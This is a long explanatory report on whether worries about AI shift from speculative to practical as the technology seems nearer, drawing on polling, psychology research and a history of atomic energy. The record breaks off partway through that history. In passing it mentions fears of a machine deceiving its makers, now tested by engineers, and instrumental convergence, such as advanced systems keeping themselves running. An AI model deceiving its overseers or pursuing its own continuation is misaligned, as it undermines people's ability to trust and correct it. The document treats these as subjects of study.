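# Do AI concerns shift from speculative to practical as the technology seems nearer?

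## What the question asks and how a shift in attention would show

The questions people ask about a technology often seem to change as it comes closer to use. They ask what it would mean for humanity and whether it might end in disaster while it is far off, then who will lose work, which safety rules apply and who pays when it goes wrong once it is about to go on sale. If the same is true of artificial intelligence (AI), a person who expects a machine as clever as a human being some time next century may wonder whether it would obey its makers, while a person whose employer installed a chatbot last week is more likely to wonder whether their job will last the year and who is liable for the chatbot's mistakes.

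The philosopher Brey (2012) describes this shift in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*. During basic research, nobody may yet know what devices will result, so ethical thinking about their consequences can be wholly speculative. When products reach the market, ethicists turn mostly to applications that exist or that someone is already considering.

Two terms recur in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may be picturing different systems. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), for example, describes it only as very advanced future AI with broad capabilities. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people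 surviving but never regaining control of their affairs. The usual argument connecting the two is that people who build a system more capable than themselves may be unable to control it.

### Speculative, practical and near

A speculative concern is a worry about what a technology would do if it gained abilities it does not have at the time. A practical concern is a worry that someone could act on now, about a technology that is in use or soon will be.

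Neither definition mentions the size of the harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if no new precautions were taken. These estimates are subjective, but they concern harms that are both enormous and close. A speculative concern can also be dull. Brey points out that people knew early in the development of nuclear energy that it would leave radioactive waste.

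Writers on AI often call this contrast "near-term" and "long-term", but Prunkl and Whittlestone show that those terms conflate four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. A concern about present systems can also be about distant effects. For example, algorithms already in use may entrench injustices that last for generations. That concern is practical by the definitions above, because the systems exist and someone could change them.

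Perceived proximity, meaning how soon people think a technology will arrive, rightly or wrongly, is another separate matter. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a dispute over its relevance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its being soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the danger now. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, did tie worry to nearness, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. But his reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim that concerns become more practical as the technology seems nearer, because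 people who ignore a danger for being remote should worry about it more as it approaches.

Part of Brey's contrast follows from the definitions alone. Before a technology exists, any worry about its use counts as speculative, because it concerns abilities the technology lacks. Once the technology is in use, the same worry counts as practical. The worry that a chatbot might help a criminal write malicious software was speculative in 2010 and is practical today. Anyone who classifies the worries of both years will therefore find more practical ones today, even if nobody has changed their mind about anything.

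A fair test therefore picks a worry by its content and follows it as the technology arrives, for example by checking whether people who feared losing control of AI ten years ago now fear it less or write about it less. Polling organisations sometimes track a single worry in this way. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for Gallup that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. The worry is the same in both years, but it is harder to say whether "technology" brings the same thing to mind.

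### Five patterns

When practical concerns take up a larger part of a debate, at least five different things may have happened.

| Pattern | What happens | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Practical concerns grow and speculative ones shrink in amount | Fewer speculative posts, articles or worried people than before |
| Addition | Practical concerns grow while speculative ones stay or grow too | A smaller speculative share, but a steady or rising count |
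| Conversion | A speculative concern survives but becomes a practical problem with tests, rules and people responsible | The old vocabulary thins out while the same feared outcome turns up in test reports, laws and job descriptions |
| Change of referent | The name of the technology stays the same while the thing it refers to changes | Answers about "AI" move, while answers about one precisely described system do not |
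| Change of speakers | Different people join the discussion | The overall mix moves, while each long-standing participant's mix stays put |

In its ordinary sense, the claim predicts that practical concerns replace speculative ones, so the grand questions fade. Replacement and addition cannot both happen, at least for one worry in one group over one period. Conversion, change of referent and change of speakers are possible explanations for the shift, and any of them can occur with either replacement or addition.

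Conversion of a speculative concern into a practical one is the easiest change to miss. Suppose people once feared that a machine would deceive its makers, and engineers now run tests to see whether a particular model lies. A researcher who searches for the old phrases will conclude that the fear has died, when it is now the subject of funded work. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and see conversion where two concerns are unrelated. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes different ways of doing the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Some people debated unlimited lifespans and direct links between minds and machines as if these were already on their way. Others waited for a genuine problem to appear, and eventually one did, the toxicity of nanoparticles. Both debates were about nanotechnology, but the fear about particles in the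 lungs did not grow out of a fear about immortality, so the toxicity debate was not a practical form of the earlier one.

Even in the best polling series, what people understand a question to be about can change over time. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. Pew presents the results as one trend, but the wording changed. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, while the later version refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)". Even with identical wording, respondents in 2021 could not have been thinking of ChatGPT, which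 OpenAI released a year later. Some of the rise may come from people changing their minds about the same technology and some from their reactions to newer technology, and the series cannot show how much comes from each.

An apparent shift in concerns may only reflect a change in who is talking, so researchers need to know who the speakers are. One way is to question the same people twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The speakers stayed nearly constant, but the two rounds took place on the same evening, so the survey could test the effect of hearing new arguments but not of AI getting nearer. Over longer periods, researchers usually rely on random sampling. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a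 myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

### Share and amount: an invented forum

In a hypothetical example, an online forum about AI has 100 posts one year, 60 about speculative concerns and 40 about practical ones. The next year it has 300 posts, 120 speculative and 180 practical. The share of attention going to speculative concerns has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the amount of attention, measured by the number of posts, has doubled. With correct arithmetic, one observer could report that the forum is losing interest in distant dangers and another that discussion of them has doubled.

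Practical concerns were added to speculative ones here. If they had replaced them, the later year would have fewer than 60 speculative posts. The speculative share falls whenever practical posts grow by a larger factor than speculative posts, even when both increase. In this case, practical posts grew 4.5-fold while speculative posts doubled.

The totals also don't show who wrote the posts. Perhaps the old members wrote 100 posts in the second year, 60 of them speculative, as before, and newcomers wrote the other 200, 60 of them speculative. The totals would be the same, even though no member's interests had changed. A table of posts by author, rather than by topic alone, would reveal this.

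The share of speculative discussion matters as well as the amount. A reader with time for 50 randomly chosen posts a year would see about 30 speculative ones in the first year and about 20 in the second, even though the forum's speculative discussion has doubled. When time or money is short, a falling share can be a loss, which is why the distinction is somewhat contentious. Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource and objects to using it on incredible futures.

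News researchers have argued for decades over how scarce public attention is and whether worries compete for it. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that public attention is zero-sum, so that one issue rises only as another falls. People have limited time and concentration, and even when interviewers let them name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. Yet when Zhu tested the theory on American polls and news coverage of the budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession of 1990 and 1991, he found that some issues competed with each other, while in other cases one issue drew attention from another but not the reverse. Thirty years later Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and still described it as unsettled whether public issues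 mainly compete or cooperate. A claim that one worry has displaced another therefore needs its own evidence, beyond the fact that attention is limited.

### What each kind of data can measure

Counts of news stories measure what editors chose to publish, not what readers worried about. On a front page or an evening broadcast, space is fixed, so a topic's share of coverage rises and falls with the amount. Zhu put a network newscast at roughly 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, so a new story pushes another out. Across all outlets, or online, the total can grow, so a count of articles on a topic has to be compared with the total to show whether the topic's share changed.

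Forum posts are a more direct sign of what people care about, but they only cover people who care enough to write. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of the forum LessWrong, measures the proportions of "abstract" and "tangible" risk in posts about AI. It also checks whether the writers split into camps, which helps somewhat in detecting whether a shift comes from different people posting. Proportions alone would not show how much was written about each kind of risk.

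Polls can reach people who never write anything, but the patterns they can show depend on how the questions are asked. Many polls ask about each worry separately. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) gives the share of Americans who call various things "a very big problem" for the country. Between February 2025 and April 2026, that share rose from 67% to 73% for the affordability of health care, from 57% to 64% for the federal budget deficit and from 25% to 36% for unemployment. Respondents who had grown more worried about unemployment did not have to say they were less worried about the deficit. Separate questions can therefore show whether each worry is growing or shrinking, which is needed to test whether new worries replace old ones or add to them. They cannot show one worry taking another's place in people's priorities. Roser reports that 73% of Americans in a September 2026 poll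 were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but this figure does not show how they would rank that concern against paying rent.

A survey question that allows only one answer shows a shift in attention, because a person who names politics, for example, can't also name the economy. Gallup has asked people around the world to name the top problem facing their country, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* that about a third of Americans named politics and government.

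The drawback of ranking is that one concern can fall only because another has risen. Suppose someone rates the danger of extinction at 7 out of 10 and the danger of unemployment at 5, and a year later rates them 7 and 9. Extinction would drop from first to second in a ranking, even though its rating had not changed. *Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) notes that earlier comparisons found that rankings somewhat arbitrarily forced two kinds of value to opposite ends of one scale, while ratings kept them separate. Ratings also have a weakness, since some respondents give everything much the same score. Even so, when Moors and colleagues used both methods, two months apart, to ask people what they valued in a job, a large portion showed similar preferences each time. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick) likewise found that the two methods gave a similar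 overall order of values, though with a different underlying structure. The best evidence on whether one concern displaces another would come from asking the same people to both rate and rank their concerns repeatedly.

Wording can tilt even a forced choice towards present concerns. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports a September 2009 experiment in which about 900 Americans were randomly given one of four versions of the question about the most important problem. When asked the traditional version, about "the country today", 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nothing were done to stop it, 10% named the economy and 25% named the environment, the most common answer. The other two versions, about the world today and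 the world in the future, gave results in between. These differences came from the wording, not from people learning anything new about the climate. A long series of polls that asks about "today" will therefore tend to miss a concern while it is speculative, even if many people hold it.

Question format also matters in surveys of experts. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of risks within their own field, then asked everyone to pick the three risks that worried them most from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked twentieth of 24 by severity but eighth as a top concern. The gap may come from experts judging risks outside their own field, or from things that the severity scale leaves out. Either way, a survey that used the severity scale in one year and the pick-three question in another would appear to show a large shift in expert opinion even if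 no one had changed their mind.

Expert surveys also measure what people say they believe, which may differ from what they know or work on. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in the study of those risks. It holds that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running.

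## Why nearness might change the questions people ask

Since the 1970s, writers on politics, technology and psychology have suggested several reasons why people might ask different questions about a technology as it gets closer. People may know more by then, may have grown bored with the old questions, or may think differently about near and distant things. It is also possible that nobody changes their mind, and the questions change because new people join the discussion. These explanations make different predictions, and some have better evidence than others.

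### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, asked how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. He argued that public attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages. In the first, only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic series of events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, alerts the public, and people are both frightened and confident that society can soon put things right. In the third, they realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem. Cars cause smog and congestion, for example, but millions of people benefit from driving them. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, avoid thinking about the problem because it is threatening, or get bored, and by then another problem is usually causing alarm. In the last stage, which Downs called "post-problem",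 the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but agencies created at the height of interest usually survive.

For a new technology, Downs's cycle would produce general alarm followed by arguments about cost, which looks like a shift from speculative to practical concerns. Both kinds of concern should then decline. But the cycle starts when a dramatic event catches the public's attention, whether or not the technology is close. Downs was also writing about existing problems, which he thought were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards. To distinguish his explanation from one based on nearness, a researcher could look at a technology that had a burst of publicity and then stayed distant. If Downs is right, alarm about it should fade even though the technology came no closer.

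Downs expected only some problems to follow the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority much more than everyone else, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and no longer be exciting. A technology that put most people's jobs at risk would lack the first characteristic, so his argument gives little reason to expect worry about job losses to fade.

Downs based the cycle on his impressions, not on data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Two thirds of the changes in environmental organisations, for example, came in the 1970s and early 1980s. But activity did not fall back to its old level, and in five areas, including defence, welfare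 and transport, it was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before. Reorganisation is only an indirect measure of public concern, although Peters and Hogwood found that the busiest periods came during or just after the peaks of concern. Their results suggest that officials can keep working on a problem after public alarm fades, as one would expect if a speculative concern had become a practical one.

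### The dilemma of control

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty (quoted and reassessed in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, changing it is slow and expensive because so much else depends on it. A country that wants to replace petrol cars, for example, also has to deal with the filling stations and refineries that serve them.

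Collingridge's dilemma is about controlling technology, but it suggests two reasons why the questions might change. First, as Brey points out, people can only speculate while the facts are missing. Second, once a technology is hard to remove, there is less point in asking whether to have it, even if that question was never settled. Someone who thinks cars were a mistake can do little about that today, but they can still propose a standard for cleaner exhausts. On this account, objections to having a technology at all should become less common when a society comes to depend on it, not when people merely expect it soon.

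Collingridge thought that competition between companies or countries could also narrow people's choices. Genus and Stirling explain that rivals may take a certain future so much for granted that they compete only over how best to reach it and stop exploring alternatives. This could happen long before the technology is in use.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Collingridge thought mistakes were hardest to correct in projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring those with low fixed costs. He also thought people could know something about a technology's effects early on, by learning from similar past decisions. Some later critics find the split between early and late too simple. They argue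 that a technology and its social uses develop together, which leaves room to influence both along the way.

People who want to avoid a debate can also exploit the dilemma by saying at first that it is too early, because nobody can yet separate fact from fiction, and later that it is too late, because the technology is everywhere. If a society never discusses whether it wants a technology, this tactic may be part of the reason.

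### Construal level theory

Collingridge's dilemma implies that people ask new questions partly because they have new facts. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope have developed since 1998, predicts a change even when the facts stay the same. A construal is the way someone pictures a thing. Trope and Liberman (2003) argue in *Temporal Construal* that people picture distant events through a few abstract features that seem essential, and near events through concrete details. For example, someone might picture a good deed as "helping another person" when it is a year away, but as giving a dollar to a homeless person on the subway when it is tonight.

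Trope and Liberman believe people learn to think about distant events in general terms. The details of an event usually become available only shortly beforehand, so this becomes a habit, and people keep doing it even when they know a distant event's details.

In one of the original experiments, from 1998, participants read a list of 19 activities and chose between two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices were "putting a key in the lock", which describes how a person does it, and "securing the house", which describes why. Participants who imagined doing these things some time next year chose significantly more "why" descriptions than those who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was large, with the two groups' averages 0.92 standard deviations apart (d = 0.92). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the "next year" group chose more "why" descriptions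 than about 82% of the "tomorrow" group.

The theory also covers choices. In another of the 1998 experiments, Liberman and Trope had students choose real academic assignments that varied in difficulty and interest. Students gave relatively more weight to interest when the assignment was in the distant future, and to difficulty when it was coming up soon. In the theory's terms, people weigh feasibility more and desirability less as an event approaches. In a later experiment, people listed what would happen on a good or a bad day, either tomorrow or a year away, and rated each event. Good days seemed better, and bad days worse, when they were a year away.

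If the same is true of technologies, we would expect people to ask what a distant invention is for and whether anyone should want it, then to ask how it works and how much trouble it will be as it gets closer. The experiment on good and bad days also suggests that people will talk more about utopia and catastrophe while a technology is far off.

But this evidence applies only loosely to artificial intelligence, because the participants imagined familiar activities, such as locking a door, a day or a year away, rather than inventions that might take decades. Abstract concerns are also not always speculative. "Algorithms should be fair" is an abstract demand about systems already in use, while a detailed story in which a future machine kills everyone with an engineered virus is concrete and speculative. Even if distance did make people think more abstractly, that would not show that it made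 them worry about technology that does not exist.

### How well the psychology has held up

The theory's central experiment did not replicate well. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) gave 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions one of four tests each. The test that repeated the 1998 comparison of tomorrow with next year had 2,941 participants and found an effect size of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the "next year" group would give more "why" answers than about 53% of the "tomorrow" group, where 50% would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, 0.003 to 0.16, just excluded zero. FORRT, an open-science organisation that tracks replications, lists the outcome as a failure.

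The other three tests did no better. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the original study, and the unlikelihood of an event had an effect of 0.03. Social distance, meaning how different another person seems from oneself, had an effect of 0.27 in the wrong direction. Calderon and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the questionnaire, whose abstract and concrete answers also differed in how positive they sounded. When they corrected for this, the effect disappeared.

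A 2015 review of the published experiments had found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction, but in 2024 other researchers had already reanalysed the same data, corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results), and estimated that the effect was near zero. *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?*, a large experiment with its analysis plan fixed in advance, compared one day with one year and found an effect in the expected direction, but much smaller than the original. The replication by Calderon and colleagues did not test choices such as the students' assignments, so desirability may still matter more at a distance. But they report that earlier attempts to replicate the theory's findings about behaviour had mixed results at best.

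Climate change is a better comparison with AI than locking a door, because people disagree about how near and how dangerous it is. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* reports two experiments that made climate change seem near or far. Participants with a distant focus relied more on their scepticism when they judged the risks and decided what to support, while those with a near focus relied more on fear. However, the result for fear appeared only when participants reported how afraid they were, not when the researchers tried to change their fear. People who report more fear may differ in other ways, so fear itself may not explain their judgements.

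If the same held for technology, people would argue about whether a distant machine was possible, but their reaction to a near one would depend on how much it frightened them. Their questions would change, but not from speculative ones about extinction to practical ones about liability. People also wouldn't necessarily care more, since the researchers concluded that making climate change seem closer would not by itself increase engagement.

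Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) measured abstraction directly in *Climate Change From a Distance*, using two surveys of Australians, with 217 and 216 people, and an experiment with 319. In all three studies, how abstractly people thought was unrelated to how distant climate change seemed to them. In the experiment, people for whom climate change was further away in time showed more environmentally friendly behaviour.

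A finding about AI also conflicts with the theory, which associates generality with distance. For *Communicating Proximity* (2022), Kirkpatrick showed Americans news content that described the economic threat from AI either in general terms or through particular cases. The general version made the effects of AI feel closer.

Practical concerns may add to speculative ones without replacing them. In *Between promise and peril* (2025), Tang, Ou and Zheng interviewed 30 users of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, and found that they considered near and distant risks and benefits at the same time. Some played down the risks and focused on what the tools could do for them, while others protected their private data, checked the output or avoided relying on it. The interviews show that people can use a technology every day and still worry about its distant effects. Thirty interviews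 are too few to establish how common this is, or whether the balance between near and distant concerns shifts over time.

### The same arguments, again and again

Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, who study the ethics of new technology, argued in 2007 that debates about very different inventions follow a common pattern. For example, supporters of genetic modification say farmers have been altering plants and animals for thousands of years, and opponents reply that breeding is slower and leaves more to chance. Opponents of a genetic test for severe disability warn that it will lead to a society with no room for disabled people, and supporters reply that people can stop at any point. When supporters say people always get used to new technology, opponents reply that this doesn't make the technology right.

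Nearness affects how well some of these arguments work. A prediction is easiest to dismiss as implausible when the future it describes is distant and depends on many other things. Nordmann makes this kind of argument when he objects to devoting ethical concern to incredible futures. His objection applies to promises as well as fears, so critics of a distant technology can use it against people raising money for that technology. Arguments about fairness also change, because before a technology exists people can dispute which research deserves funding, but once it is on sale they can also dispute who gets it and who bears the burdens.

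A concern may also disappear because people get used to what worried them. Around 1995, many people said they did not want a mobile phone because they disliked being reachable everywhere. Twenty years later, people were getting angry with friends who didn't answer quickly. Their standards had changed, although nobody had shown that constant availability was harmless. Polls on this worry in both years would show a decline, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that the problem had gone away.

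Swierstra and Rip described which arguments recur but didn't measure how often people make each one at each stage, so their work can't show whether speculative concerns decline. It does give a reason to be careful with historical examples, because if most of the arguments are available from the start, a historian can make almost any debate look like a shift from speculative to practical concerns by picking a grand early prophecy and a later safety regulation.

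### Objections that fade without an answer

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Seduced by Tech*, an essay on his blog, that people judge imagined technologies by abstract principles and allow few exceptions. Once they see others enjoying a technology, he says, its concrete benefits win them over, and their old objections fade whether or not anyone has answered them.

Critics of the first steam trains, for example, predicted that the speed would stop passengers from breathing, and that trains would weaken morals and community ties and blur class differences. Opposition faded quickly once people had ridden on them. Hanson thinks the predictions about morals, community and class came true, and that nobody minded enough to give up trains. He makes a similar point about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which faces little opposition today although nobody has settled whether it degrades human dignity.

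He also discusses the imaginary transporter from *Star Trek*, which scans a traveller's body and builds a new one somewhere else. In surveys, between two thirds and four fifths of ordinary people say they would commute this way. Philosophers learn to ask whether the person who steps out is the same one who stepped in, and only 36% of 932 philosophers thought they would survive the trip. The two groups answered different questions, so this doesn't show that philosophical training makes people more cautious. The philosopher Mark Walker offers a closer comparison, based on discussing the problem with about a thousand students. About half thought they would still be themselves at the other end when they imagined being about to enter the machine, but almost all thought they were still themselves when they imagined having just come out. This is Walker's recollection of his classes, not a controlled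 experiment.

Part of Hanson's argument depends on the idea that people think more abstractly about distant things, and the replications have weakened that part. But he also points out, independently of that idea, that opposing an imagined technology carries little risk. Most imagined technologies fail, so the critic is unlikely to look foolish, and there are few users or companies to retaliate. Opposing something that millions of people already use is more awkward. Speculative objections could therefore disappear from public debate while people still hold them privately, and only an anonymous survey would detect them.

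Hanson's historical cases are all technologies that people eventually accepted, which makes acceptance look more inevitable than it may be. Seeing a technology in use answers some objections better than others. A passenger who has ridden a fast train has good evidence that speed doesn't stop people from breathing. Someone who has used a helpful chatbot for a year has learned something about that chatbot, but very little about whether a much more capable system would obey its makers. If that person stops worrying about the more capable system anyway, the worry will have faded without being answered, as Hanson predicts.

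Hanson expects this to happen with "ems", hypothetical computer copies of human brains. He thinks people who now doubt that an em could be conscious would mostly drop the doubt once they could meet ems and hear them argue their own case. He admits that people who ignore abstract concerns in this way are sometimes harmed, but he doesn't think they usually are.

### Who has a reason to speak

All of these explanations are about why people change their minds or their interests. But the mix of concerns can also change because more people have a reason to talk about a technology once it exists. Before there is a product, companies have nothing to sell, customers have no injuries to sue over, insurers have no accident records from which to set prices, and regulators may have no legal power to act. When the product arrives, they all have work to do, mostly on safety rules, contracts and compensation.

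Genus and Stirling mention earlier research that treated insurers, charities and campaign groups as third parties who can give or deny a new technology credibility. An insurer that refuses to cover a machine may delay its use as much as a philosopher who objects to it, but the two will write about very different things.

Once such groups exist, they tend to sustain attention to their subject. Peters and Hogwood note that a new government agency has staff whose jobs depend on the issue, and often an organised group of clients it must consult. Both can lose benefits if policy changes. This helps explain why government activity stayed high after its peak, when Downs would have expected the public to be bored.

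If incentives are the main cause, practical concerns should grow in both number and share, while the people already discussing speculative ones continue as before. The timing of this shift should also follow events such as the first sale, lawsuit or law more closely than forecasts of when the technology will arrive. Two countries with the same forecasts but different liability rules should have different debates. Incentives could produce all of these patterns without changing how abstractly people think.

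But incentives also produce speculation. Scientists who need money for a distant technology have a reason to promise a revolution, which invites equally large fears. When the human genome was presented in 2000, the British prime minister Tony Blair predicted a medical revolution more important than antibiotics. A company already selling a product may also gain from talking about what its next one will do. Paying customers therefore bring practical concerns to the debate, but the reasons for making grand claims remain.

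## Atomic energy, 1913 to 1963

In 1913 H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. Nobody knew then how to build such a weapon, or whether it was possible. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Wells's speculative concern had come true, and the records are good enough to trace it from his novel to an arms treaty in 1963.

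Wells drew on the popular science of Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford in Montreal. In 1903 Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. Rutherford joked in the same year that a wave of exploding atoms might turn the whole planet into helium or similar gases. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collected four decades of similar remarks. In 1922 Francis Aston, whose precise measurements of atomic weights showed how much energy atoms contain, considered whether all the water on earth might detonate at once. He thought the chance too remote to take seriously and compared people who wanted to suppress the research to apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food.

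Radioactivity also raised practical worries from the start. Radium burned the skin. In his 1905 Nobel lecture, Pierre Curie warned that it could paralyse or kill, and that criminals might misuse it.

Atomic power seemed nearer at some times and further away at others. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and newspapers looked forward to boundless energy. Rutherford, who ran their laboratory, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was talking "moonshine". He was right about that method. Each split released plenty of energy, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, so the machine used far more energy than it produced. In January 1936, less than three years before the decisive discovery of fission, Niels Bohr, one of the best-informed people in the world on the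 subject, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the remoter the goal seemed.

### Szilard's patent

Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year and who remembered Wells's novel. He realised that the low hit rate would not matter if each reaction set off the next in a chain reaction. If an atom absorbs one neutron and releases two, and each of those strikes another atom, the number of reactions doubles at every step. After 80 steps it passes a million billion billion, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

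Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He wrongly thought beryllium would work, and Rutherford had already thrown him out of his office over an earlier scheme. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Szilard also proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. He predicted that people would think it too early to act until it was too late, a dilemma Collingridge described in 1980.

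Szilard told the British government that a bomb was a small but real possibility, not that it was likely. Unlike his colleagues, who had read the same physics and in many cases heard the same prophecies, he was willing to take precautions on a small chance. For him, the concern had become practical while most experts still thought the technology was remote.

### Whether to publish, and who would be first

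In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts from a chemical reaction. A bomb or a power station now depended on whether each split also released enough neutrons to split more nuclei.

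Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep any answer secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real. In March 1939 their group at Columbia University found that each split released about two neutrons. German troops had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and after a long argument Fermi agreed to ask the journal to delay publishing the papers. Bohr and leading British physicists also agreed to cooperate.

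The plan failed in Paris because Frédéric Joliot's team disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and money to rivals. They had also seen a press report that wrongly implied Americans had already published the key result. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, and within days scientists in Germany and Britain were alerting their governments.

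Refugees from fascism led the push for secrecy. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing. The question of who would build the bomb first became urgent because war, as well as the bomb, was getting closer. American physicists finally set up their own system of censorship in June 1940, when France was falling. They had already withheld one result, which showed that carbon could be used in a reactor. Weart thinks that withholding it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly ruled carbon out.

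Moral debate among nuclear physicists came late, whereas it should have come early and faded if nearness turned people from questions of meaning to questions of detail. Badash and colleagues found that physicists in 1939 openly discussed bombs, neutrons and German rivals, but hardly discussed whether building such a weapon would be right. Most thought the weapon was impossible or a job for the next generation. The physicists Badash and colleagues identified as refusing or avoiding bomb work did so later, mostly from 1942 onwards. Joseph Platt, for example, worked on radar instead, partly because he thought it perverse to make a huge bomb the first use of a great discovery.

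There were exceptions earlier and outside this group. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had written in 1922 that scientists must consider themselves responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. In 1939 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow raised the ethics of the bomb but concluded that there was no ethical problem, because every large laboratory would reach the same results and America had to get there before Germany. *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (Harrington, 1940) reassured readers of *Scientific American* about the chain reaction. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare form of uranium, not tons, which made it possible to build one during the war.

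### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Rutherford's joke about blowing up the planet became a technical question in 1942. The physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium (Hackaday, *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire*, 2023). If this released enough heat to fuse neighbouring atoms, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the bomb project, reportedly said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

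An ordinary fire spreads if each burning patch heats the next enough to light it, and goes out if heat escapes too quickly. To work out whether nuclear reactions could spread through air in the same way, physicists needed to know how much energy the reactions would produce at a given temperature and how fast the hot air would lose it.

Air is mostly nitrogen, so the main danger was that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Nuclei repel each other electrically and must collide at great speed to react, which requires extremely high temperatures. At those temperatures electrons also move fast, and they give off radiation as they pass nuclei. Because air is transparent to this radiation, most of the energy would escape without heating the surrounding air. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the electrons radiated it.

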